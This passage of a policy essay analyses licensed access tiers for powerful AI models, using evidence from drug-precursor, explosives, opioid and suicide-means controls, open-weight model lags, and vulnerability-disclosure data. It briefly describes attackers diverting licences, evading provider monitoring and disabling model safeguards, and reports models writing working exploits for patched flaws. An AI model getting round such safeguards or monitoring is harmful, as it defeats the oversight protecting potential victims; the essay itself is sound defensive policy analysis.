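Private Safety Processing should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen login, because the customer wants to catch them and can read the evidence. It is much weaker if the customer is a front for attackers, who won't investigate themselves. OpenAI then has only a category and a severity rating to judge by. If most alerts concern honest users, as in the example, OpenAI has to choose between suspending many honest users and letting some attackers continue.

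One way to reduce this problem is to require highest-tier customers to agree in advance to disclose the content that triggered the most serious alerts. Some honest firms would probably refuse because they have promised their clients confidentiality.

### Methamphetamine ingredients

Governments have far more experience controlling dangerous chemicals than controlling AI. Methamphetamine is a useful case because people can make it from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold and allergy medicines.

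In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of ingredients to methamphetamine makers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

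The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and drug arrests were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months. *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who attributed the initial success to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients. The thesis *Precursor to crime* points out that their data cover only California, so the effects elsewhere may have differed. But if even this operation disrupted the market for only a year or two, closing some of the many suppliers of illicit AI access is unlikely to have a longer effect.

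State governments later restricted the medicines themselves, for example by requiring sellers to keep them behind the counter, limit how much each customer could buy and record buyers' names. States introduced their laws at different times, so *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) could compare places with and without them. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36 per cent. But the study found no evidence of a change in consumption or drug-related arrests, which suggests that people obtained methamphetamine made elsewhere.

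Prescription rules had a similar result. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker concluded that requiring a prescription can reduce the number of small methamphetamine laboratories, but found no evidence that it affected the drug's price. They expected little effect on use, because production could move out of state. The price evidence supports this expectation, since a serious shortage should have made the drug more expensive.

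These rules mainly changed where people made the drug and did little to change how much of it they used. Having fewer home laboratories still has some value, because they cause fires and expose people nearby to toxic chemicals. Licensing AI offers no such local benefit, because an attacker who switches to another model can still strike the same victims.

The state laws combined logs with limits on purchases, so the fall in laboratories can't be credited to the logs alone. The logs are also evidence for only part of the detection argument. People with colds sign the same log as people buying for a laboratory, so the log doesn't remove honest buyers from the group that investigators have to search. This resembles monitoring inside a licensed tier, where a few offenders hide among many identified customers.

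### Explosives ingredients

European rules on explosives ingredients separate legitimate users from everyone else. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations. A country may license individuals to buy some of them, up to a higher limit, after considering why they need the chemical, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. Businesses and farmers don't need a licence, but the seller must check their identity, trade and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months.

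Other ingredients, such as acetone, have so many everyday uses that anyone can still buy them. For both groups of chemicals, shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. They must also report suspicious attempts to buy, even if they refuse the sale.

Licensing can make misuse of restricted chemicals easier to detect. Most people with a legitimate need for them can prove their trade or apply for a licence, so an attempt to buy without either is a stronger sign of possible misuse than it would be if everyone could buy freely. A national contact point can also link attempts at different shops. AI developers would have to share alerts to get the same benefit, because an attacker can split an operation between several companies' models.

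A 2013 European Union regulation let countries allow the public to buy some restricted chemicals without a licence if the seller registered the sale. The 2019 regulation that replaced it removed that option, so private buyers now need a licence from the authorities before the sale.

It is much less clear whether the rules have prevented attacks. In the preamble to the 2019 regulation, EU legislators credited the earlier rules with reducing the threat, but did not estimate what would have happened without them. The new regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by February 2026. No study seems to have isolated the effect of either regulation on bombings, which are so rare that even a large effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. So there is no good basis for saying whether the rules reduced misuse or mainly changed who could buy the chemicals.

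The number of suspicious-transaction reports can't show whether licensing makes misuse easier to detect, because it may rise when shop staff get better training as well as when more people plan attacks. Two other figures would be more useful: the share of reports that led investigators to a real plot, and the share of known plotters whose purchases nobody had reported. AI developers could publish the equivalents for their licensed tiers. They could calculate the first from their own alerts, but for the second they would need outside investigators to trace attacks back to the accounts used to prepare them.

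## What refused users do next

An AI developer that turns down an application seldom learns what the applicant does next, and the same is true of a shop that refuses to sell someone an explosives ingredient. Yet how much harm a refusal prevents depends on the applicant's *outside option*, their best alternative to a licence. A refused attacker may give up, wait for something better, accept a weaker tool, or switch to one that does more damage than the licensed tool would have.

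Suppose each attacker would have done one unit of harm with the licensed tool. After refusal, a share *w* of them switch to an alternative that is *h* times as harmful. The others do *r* units each on average, because some give up and some make do with less. Refusal then increases total harm if

*w* > (1 − *r*)/(*h* − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5 and the alternative is three times as harmful, refusal increases total harm once more than 20 per cent of attackers switch. If the alternative is ten times as harmful, the threshold is about 5 per cent. An attacker may do more damage with a weaker tool if nobody monitors it.

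No study seems to have examined what people do after an AI developer refuses them access. The best evidence comes from controls on painkillers, household gas and pesticides, which saved anywhere from no lives to thousands.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that releases the drug slowly over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the pill as prescribed could still take it as before, so the change worked like a refusal aimed only at misuse.

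Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014, according to a national survey. Over the same period, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states to test whether the new OxyContin pill caused the rise in heroin deaths. If it did, deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before 2010, heroin death rates were similar in states with high and low misuse, and followed similar trends. Afterwards they rose fastest in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse caused by the new pill led to about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied nationally, this estimate implies that the new pill could explain up to 80 per cent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

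Other opioid policies changed at about the same time, including a crackdown on Florida clinics that prescribed painkillers freely, but the result held when the team left out Florida. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the growth in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not. Some researchers object that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths had risen slightly since 2007, but point out that it doesn't explain the sudden acceleration in 2010.

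Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) used monthly figures in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* to date the change more precisely. Heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, the month after the reformulation. They rose most in states where people had used a lot of oxycodone and where earlier heroin deaths suggested that heroin was already easy to get. Evans and colleagues found that combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall, because each opioid death the new pill prevented was offset by one more heroin death.

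Even a minority of OxyContin misusers switching to heroin could have produced this result, because heroin is so much more dangerous that their switch can cancel the benefit of everyone else's lower use. In a survey of 153 people who had misused OxyContin, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs in response to the new pill. Of those, 70 per cent had chosen heroin, or about 23 per cent of the whole sample. Only 3 per cent of the sample had stopped abusing drugs. The sample is small and came from treatment programmes, but the results fit the arithmetic above.

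Neither study covers deaths after 2014. The new pill may also have kept some people from starting to misuse opioids, a benefit that would take longer to appear.

### Household gas

The gas that British homes used for cooking and heating once contained a lot of carbon monoxide, and in 1963 it accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then gradually removed the carbon monoxide for reasons of cost and technology, not to prevent suicide.

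Clarke and Mayhew (1988) reported in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that by 1975 gas suicides had almost disappeared and annual suicides by all methods had fallen from 5,714 to 3,693. Suicides were increasing in most other European countries over the same period.

If everyone had switched to another method, the total number of suicides would not have fallen, but some people may have switched. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by other methods generally rose as gas suicides fell, markedly so in some groups.

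Other countries also made their gas safer, with less encouraging results. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. The rates they collected imply these changes in deaths per 100,000 people:

| Country and period | Gas suicides | Suicides by other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
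| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −8.7 | +0.7 | −8.0 |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −4.0 | +3.1 | −0.9 |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | −1.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |

Even if every additional suicide by another method was a switch from gas, switching offset only about 8 per cent of the fall in gas suicides in England and Wales. (Another study in the review found a larger rise in other methods there, of 28 per cent.) In Scotland, switching could have offset about three-quarters of the fall. In the Netherlands, suicides by other methods rose by two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell, so most of that rise must have had another cause. Lim and colleagues concluded that changes in other methods mostly followed longer-term trends. That seems right for the Netherlands, but the Scottish figures are consistent with a good deal of switching.

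### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka provides a better test, because it banned some very toxic pesticides and later some much less toxic ones.

Between 2008 and 2011 Sri Lanka phased out three pesticides that had caused many deaths. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) compared police records with the trend before the bans. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend predicted and 394 more suicides by other methods. (The article's text gives 645 for other methods, but the 394 in its table fits the overall result better.) Total suicides were 495 below the trend (95 per cent confidence interval 191 to 828). Switching to other methods may therefore have offset almost half of the reduction in pesticide suicides, but the bans still appear to have saved hundreds of lives a year.

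Hospital records help explain why. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, studied 79,780 patients at ten hospitals. After the first bans, the share of pesticide patients who died fell by an estimated 67 per cent. Medicines also accounted for a growing share of poisonings, and patients who took them were much more likely to survive, so even people who switched were often safer.

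From 2015, Sri Lanka restricted four less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to poisoning. This time the number of poisonings did not fall, and the death rate among pesticide patients was roughly double what the earlier trend predicted. Noghrehchi and colleagues suggest that people had moved to more toxic products still on sale. The study has no comparison country, and fewer hospitals took part after 2016, so other changes could have contributed. Still, we would expect this contrast given the outside option.

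All these policies removed a product or made it safer. Britain tried something closer to an access tier in 1972, when it began requiring an occupational licence to buy a toxic weedkiller in concentrated form. Suicides involving the weedkiller rose from between 5 and 10 in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Finland introduced a licence for a toxic insecticide in 1960, and suicides involving it fell by about four-fifths over the next 13 years, although suicides overall did not. These before-and-after counts can't show what the licences achieved, but they give no reason to expect a licence to work as well as a ban.

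The wider evidence on restricting access to means of suicide is favourable but often weak. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 systematic reviews and rated 12 of them critically low in quality. It still concluded that bans on highly hazardous pesticides reduce suicide.

### Why the outcomes differ

The most important difference is how dangerous the remaining options are. People who switched from OxyContin to heroin were taking a deadlier drug, while many Sri Lankans who poisoned themselves switched from pesticides to medicines that were less likely to kill them.

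What refused users do next also depends on how long their demand lasts. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that a suicidal crisis is usually short and that many people strongly prefer one method, so an obstacle may delay an attempt until the crisis has passed. Opioid dependence lasts much longer, so a person who can't get one drug will still want a substitute the next day.

What refused users do next also depends on how easily they can get a substitute. Heroin was cheap, and the shift to it was greatest in the states where it was already easy to find.

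Attackers who use AI probably include both casual and determined people. A curious teenager or an angry former employee may lose interest if the first model refuses. A ransomware gang has a lasting financial motive and the skills to find another tool, so it behaves more like a dependent drug user. Refusal should therefore prevent more attacks by impulsive novices than by professionals, though nobody seems to have measured either effect.

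### Open-weight models

For most refused users with some technical skill, the chief outside option is an open-weight model. Such models are now only months behind the best closed ones, though the estimates differ:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
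| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | About 3 months |

The hacking estimates come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch AI's later figure doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

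Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones can vary a lot with the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public scores may therefore make open-weight models look more capable than they are. Raschka's estimate also compares them with closed models that anyone can use, so open-weight models may be further behind the specialised models that only licensed customers get.

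For a refused user, however, whether a model will help matters as much as how capable it is. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5 per cent of advanced hacking requests under ordinary access. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A slightly older model that complies is more useful to an attacker than a newer one that refuses. It is also a better product than most criminal chatbots, and The Decoder notes that open models cost much less to run than closed ones.

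Honest professionals can also turn to open-weight models. A tester who gives up on a licence and downloads one does no harm, but the developer of the licensed model loses a customer. If someone then steals or misuses the downloaded model, the developer has no chance to notice and nobody can cut off access.

Companies that release open-weight models can weaken this outside option. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only a small part of the improvement. The removal also doesn't affect rival models, and an attacker will choose whichever model is most useful.

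As open-weight models improve, refusing a licence or stopping one from being diverted prevents less harm. Suppose an attacker could do 100 units of damage with a licensed model and 40 with the best open one. A diverted licence adds 60 units. If a new open model raises the 40 to 80, the diverted licence adds only 20. Total harm still rises, because every attacker who can run the open model now has a better tool.

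### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that blocked some requests about hacking and biology, and gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer because it was difficult to separate foreigners from Americans.

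Officials believed that users could disable Fable 5's safeguards and get the abilities of Mythos 5. The order excluded people by nationality, which is a crude test of intent. It shut out foreign security teams along with foreign attackers, and Anthropic's response shut out American teams too.

A Chinese competitor released a new model the next day, which shows how quickly customers who lose one supplier may find another. The timing isn't evidence that the restriction caused the release, because the developers must have prepared it before the directive.

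The suspension was temporary. By the G7 summit later that month, the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to assess how serious a flaw in a model is. By August, Anthropic was again supplying both models to businesses.

The effect on customers' plans may last longer. RUSI argues that the episode showed allied countries that they could lose a leading model overnight, which gives them a reason to build their own or rely on open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. RUSI's prediction is based on incentives rather than a count of customers who left. But the piracy studies suggest that people who have learned to use an alternative are hard to win back, and the same may be true of companies that have rebuilt their software around an open model.

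Some security experts thought the restriction was pointless. Bruce Schneier told WIRED that other models would match Anthropic's within months, and that open models would do so slightly later (*'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*). Uren (2026) takes a similar view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Anthropic's Logan Graham had said in April that the world should prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months.

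These arguments show that a restriction won't last, but a six-month delay can still matter if people use it well. The delay matters much less if the restriction also stops defenders from using the model during those months, as the June suspension did.

### How much time refusal buys

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) sets out a framework in which an actor tries to acquire a dangerous capability when its value to them exceeds its cost. Once a leading developer has shown that a capability is possible, copying it usually gets cheaper each year as chips improve, training becomes more efficient and know-how spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number the authorities will tolerate. Controls can therefore become less effective even if the rules stay the same.

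A little arithmetic shows why such controls buy time rather than permanent safety. Suppose the cost of a capability halves every six months. A control that doubles the cost delays each actor by six months, and one that makes it eight times as expensive delays them by 18 months. In general, a control that multiplies the cost by *k* buys

log₂(*k*) × the time the cost takes to halve

Each further doubling of the cost buys only another six months, and a faster fall in costs shortens the delay from every control.

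Enforcement becomes more expensive in the meantime. If each halving of the cost increases the number of interested actors by half, 100 actors become about 1,140 after three years. An agency that has to investigate each one separately then needs more than eleven times its original budget. An agency whose costs only double with each tenfold increase in actors needs a little over twice its original budget. Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows.

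Failure isn't inevitable in this framework, because policy can influence some of its causes. But controls such as export restrictions mainly affect actors for whom the capability is barely worth its cost. A government or a rich criminal group that values it at a hundred times the cost will pay the higher price. Sytsma recommends using the time before the capability becomes cheap to protect against the harm itself, especially by controlling what an attacker needs besides the model. Those things may stay scarce for longer.

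Attackers who are refused a licence can't use the newest closed models, but they can use open-weight ones as easily as before. The refusal therefore delays them by roughly the time open models take to catch up, which is currently six or seven months for hacking if Epoch AI's estimate is right. The delay will be longer for novices who can't run an open model themselves, and shorter for attackers who can improve one with their own software.

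A developer could review its licence requirements whenever a strong open-weight model appears. If that model can do a task well and without refusing, requiring a licence for the same task burdens honest users and denies little to a capable attacker. The developer should test the open model on realistic attacks rather than rely on public benchmarks, which may understate the gap between that model and its own. It should also consider how many people can run the open model, because a hosted service that needs no technical skill could still bring the capability to novices who would otherwise have given up.

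## Whether licensed defenders make attacks less rewarding

Delaying attackers by six months is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to repair software. If they repair enough of it, an attacker who later obtains a powerful model will find fewer ways to use it. This would reduce the harm from every attacker, including those who run open-weight models and never deal with a developer.

The argument has five steps: licensed defenders find flaws before attackers do; the people responsible for the software fix them; users install the fixes before anyone exploits the flaws; the remaining flaws are harder to exploit; and attackers therefore gain less from illicit access, and fewer seek it.

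A weak step limits the value of the others. Suppose defenders find 80 per cent of exploitable flaws before attackers do, half of those flaws get a fix in time, and half of the affected devices install the fix in time. Only 20 per cent of the exposure disappears. Finding every flaw first would raise that to 25 per cent, while getting every fix installed in time would raise it to 40 per cent.

Even a modest benefit from licensed defenders could determine whether licensing reduces total harm. In the worked example, 1 per cent diversion raised the number of malicious users from 1,000 to 1,092. Total harm would still fall if defenders' work cut the average damage per attacker by more than 8.4 per cent.

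### Differential access

*Differential access* means shaping access to AI so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Its advocates argue that developers have focused too much on what attackers might do with a capability and too little on what defenders lose without it. Because attackers who are refused access can often build or find another model, even the strictest policy should give some defenders access.

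The more dangerous the capability, the fewer organisations should have it. Developers would choose organisations by how well they can protect and use the tool, and by how many other people depend on their work. A company whose software runs in a thousand hospitals is a better first customer than any one of those hospitals, because a single fix can protect them all. But some organisations that badly need help, such as small water companies, are also among the least able to use a hacking model safely.

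### From finding flaws to fixing them

OpenAI's November results are strong evidence that licensed models can find flaws. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. The model also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and built working exploits for 948 of them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol built working exploits for 166 with the same testing system. International Business Times reported that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown.

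An exploit shows that a flaw is dangerous but doesn't protect anyone from it. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to *maintainers*, the people who look after the software. It is unclear how many of the flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA, relaying a CyberScoop report, wrote that the owners had patched everything. But Help Net Security reported fixes for "many" of the Firefox flaws, and The Free Press Journal described other fixes as still in progress. Incomplete patching is more plausible so soon after the discovery.

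The Linux work reportedly cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per working exploit. That is a low price for a defender, and an attacker with a diverted licence would pay the same.

Anthropic's results show more clearly where the process slows down. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
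|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | No figure |

(Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside check.)

As of May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Since then, Anthropic has reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers have fixed about three. At their current pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong and some flaws don't need fixing.

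VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, taken from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. That is probably too low, because VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic. An entry doesn't prove that a fix exists, however. Even by Anthropic's own count, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

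The findings also vary in value. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

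Companies that own their code can fix it faster than open-source maintainers can. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used its Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported to them. Large software makers have also disclosed more flaws. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

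But the customers who made those 2,100 repairs used Claude Opus 4.7, which is generally available without a licence, so the repairs can't be attributed to licensing.

### How a patch helps attackers

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing a program's old version with the patched one and working out what mistake the changes correct. They can then build an exploit for devices that still run the old version. This used to take experts days or weeks, which gave users time to update.

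In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how much AI speeds up writing exploits for flaws that have already been patched. They gave models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites. Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Fixes took a median of 19 days to reach users after appearing in Mozilla's public code.

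The team also gave the model 21 patches for the Windows kernel, without the source code. It built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of enrolled devices. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the model would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update.

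A real attack would take more work than the experiment did. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser, and an attacker must already have access to a Windows machine to use exploits of this kind. The models also ran with their safeguards off. Still, the experiment suggests that models can remove much of the delay that made slow updating tolerable.

Publishing a patch can therefore increase the danger for a while. Suppose attackers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw by themselves in the next few months. If the maker publishes a patch, attackers will certainly have an exploit, but by then only 40 per cent of devices will lack the fix. The patch raises the expected share of exposed devices from 10 to 40 per cent. If attackers had a 60 per cent chance of finding the flaw anyway, the patch would cut that share by a third, from 60 to 40 per cent. Exposure also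 keeps falling after a patch as more users update, whereas an unpatched flaw stays open.

AI makes it more likely that attackers will find a flaw independently, which strengthens the case for fixing it quickly. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* cites the company's view that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Consistent with this, VulnCheck's count of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, though some of these could be flaws that Claude reported twice.

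### Who has to install the fixes

Organisations were getting slower at installing fixes even before Mythos. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that the average time to fully fix a critical flaw had risen from 32 to 43 days. The median organisation also had about 50 per cent more such flaws to fix than a year earlier. The study covers November 2024 to October 2025, before the recent surge in patches, which may have made the delays worse.

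Open-source fixes go through more steps before they reach users. A volunteer may repair a shared component quickly, but every company that uses it then has to put the new version into its own product and send that to customers. Tim Willis of Google's flaw-hunting team says in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* that a flaw isn't fixed for users until they install the update.

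Volunteer maintainers are short of time. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research which found that, in 94 per cent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 per cent of the new code. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pays security researchers to check findings and test patches before maintainers see them, and projects accepted dozens of patches from its first five-day sprint. This seems a better use of money than sending volunteers more reports.

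Small utilities usually buy their software, so they have to wait for the supplier to fix it. Industrial equipment may also have firmware that only the supplier can change, or fixed maintenance periods. When the security company Dragos tested a model on a mock power plant, it found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software used with the relays that protect electrical equipment. A small electricity company that found the same flaws couldn't fix them itself.

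OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources. Subsidised access could help a utility find forgotten accounts, unsafe settings and equipment that it should disconnect from the internet, but it won't provide an engineer to install updates at night or a spare pump to use while the main one is offline. The programme would improve safety more if it also paid for such staff and equipment.

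Each subsidised licence is also another account to protect, and a water company with two IT staff may protect it badly. Where possible, a security firm could run the model for many small utilities instead.

### Whether the remaining flaws are harder to exploit

One good example of a fix spoiling attackers' plans comes from Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays hackers for new exploits. Two days before the contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. The contestants had presumably relied on that flaw, though they may have withdrawn for other reasons. A patch may disrupt criminals less, because they can target people who haven't updated, whereas contestants have to break into an up-to-date browser.

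An attacker may need only one remaining flaw. If a program has ten equally useful flaws and defenders have an independent 90 per cent chance of removing each, the chance that none remains is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the chance of removing each flaw is 99 per cent, the chance that none remains is about 90 per cent. Repairs may therefore do little to stop an attacker until nearly all the flaws are gone, although each repair makes the remaining ones take longer to find.

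Firefox does not seem close to running out of unknown flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, and GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 serious ones several months later. The smaller number isn't evidence that flaws are running out, because the first count includes flaws of every severity and the searches used different models. Mozilla has nevertheless argued that AI could eventually end the era of unknown flaws, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

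A more reliable approach is to reduce how much code an attacker can reach. After Anthropic examined the remote login program OpenSSH, OpenSSH's developers put about 20 per cent of its code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in (TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*). This protects against flaws in that code that nobody has found yet.

Whether an attack is profitable depends on its cost as well as its chance of success. If a successful attack earns $50,000 and the exploit costs $20,000 to build, the attack is profitable on average only when its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, that threshold falls to 4 per cent. Defenders would have to make success ten times less likely to offset the saving. Some attackers will also switch to stolen passwords, which software patches don't prevent.

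### Are there fewer successful attacks?

The available figures don't show a fall in exploitation. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found evidence of attackers exploiting 495 flaws for the first time, which its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* reports as a 10 per cent increase over the previous six months. Rapid7 reported that newly exploited flaws rose by as much as 40 per cent over the year to the second quarter, while the number of serious flaws published doubled.

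VulnCheck also calculated that newly exploited flaws had fallen to 1.4 per cent of the number published, from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. This percentage can fall without any drop in attacks if defenders publish more flaws.

The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication, when few users could have had a fix, is more encouraging. It fell from 28.93 per cent in 2025 to 23.43 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026*. If the second half of 2025 matched the year's average, the number of such flaws fell from about 130 in that half to 116 in the next, while the number exploited after publication rose from about 320 to 379. We would expect this if defenders were finding more flaws first but users were installing fixes too slowly. However, the 2026 figures cover only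 half a year, and Glasswing began in the middle of it.

Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws whose discovery VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that users installed the fixes in time. Even so, Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's criticism of Glasswing, thinks the evidence so far suggests that advanced AI helps defenders more than attackers (Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*).

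All these figures count flaws, and one flaw can lead to a single break-in or to thousands. They also can't show how many attacks would have happened without licensed defenders. Anthropic has more findings than people to check them, so it could help answer that by choosing at random which of several similar projects to help first. It could then compare how often attackers exploit those projects and the ones still waiting. It would have to exempt the most urgent flaws from the random ordering.

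### Why defenders need a lead

A fix helps only if defenders can check, repair and install it before attackers find and exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Adding Verizon's 43 days for installation gives about two months, well within the six or seven months by which open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking. But the two-week average leaves out flaws that nobody has patched. By November, nearly seven months after Glasswing launched, roughly 28,000 of the possible flaws Anthropic had found were still waiting to be checked or reported to maintainers.

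Even a short lead over attackers can have lasting value for defenders, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after attackers catch up. But programmers keep adding new code, and each stronger model finds flaws that earlier ones missed. Defenders therefore need early access to each new generation of models and enough people to handle the flaws it finds. Licensing more testers does little to extend the lead if their reports wait in the same queue for repair.

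The lead is valuable in software because one fix can protect millions of devices at almost no extra cost. Other kinds of harm can't be repaired this way. A bank can warn its customers about a new kind of fraud, but it can't make all of them recognise it, and a hospital that closes a security hole can't recover the records that thieves have already copied. Defenders against a new disease would need to develop, manufacture and distribute a countermeasure. When a weakness has no quick remedy, discovering it early may help attackers more than defenders.

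## Biology, where one diversion could be too many

A new disease has no quick remedy, so one successful misuse of a biological capability could do enormous damage before anyone can respond. A licensed tier for biology therefore has to meet a different standard.

Fraud and most hacking cause *cumulative harm*. Each incident adds a little to the total, so halving the average rate of misuse roughly halves the damage. A pathogen that spreads from person to person could cause *single-event harm*, in which one user does more damage than all the others put together. The number of licensees therefore matters as well as the average rate of misuse, as it does with leaks of Claude Mythos Preview.

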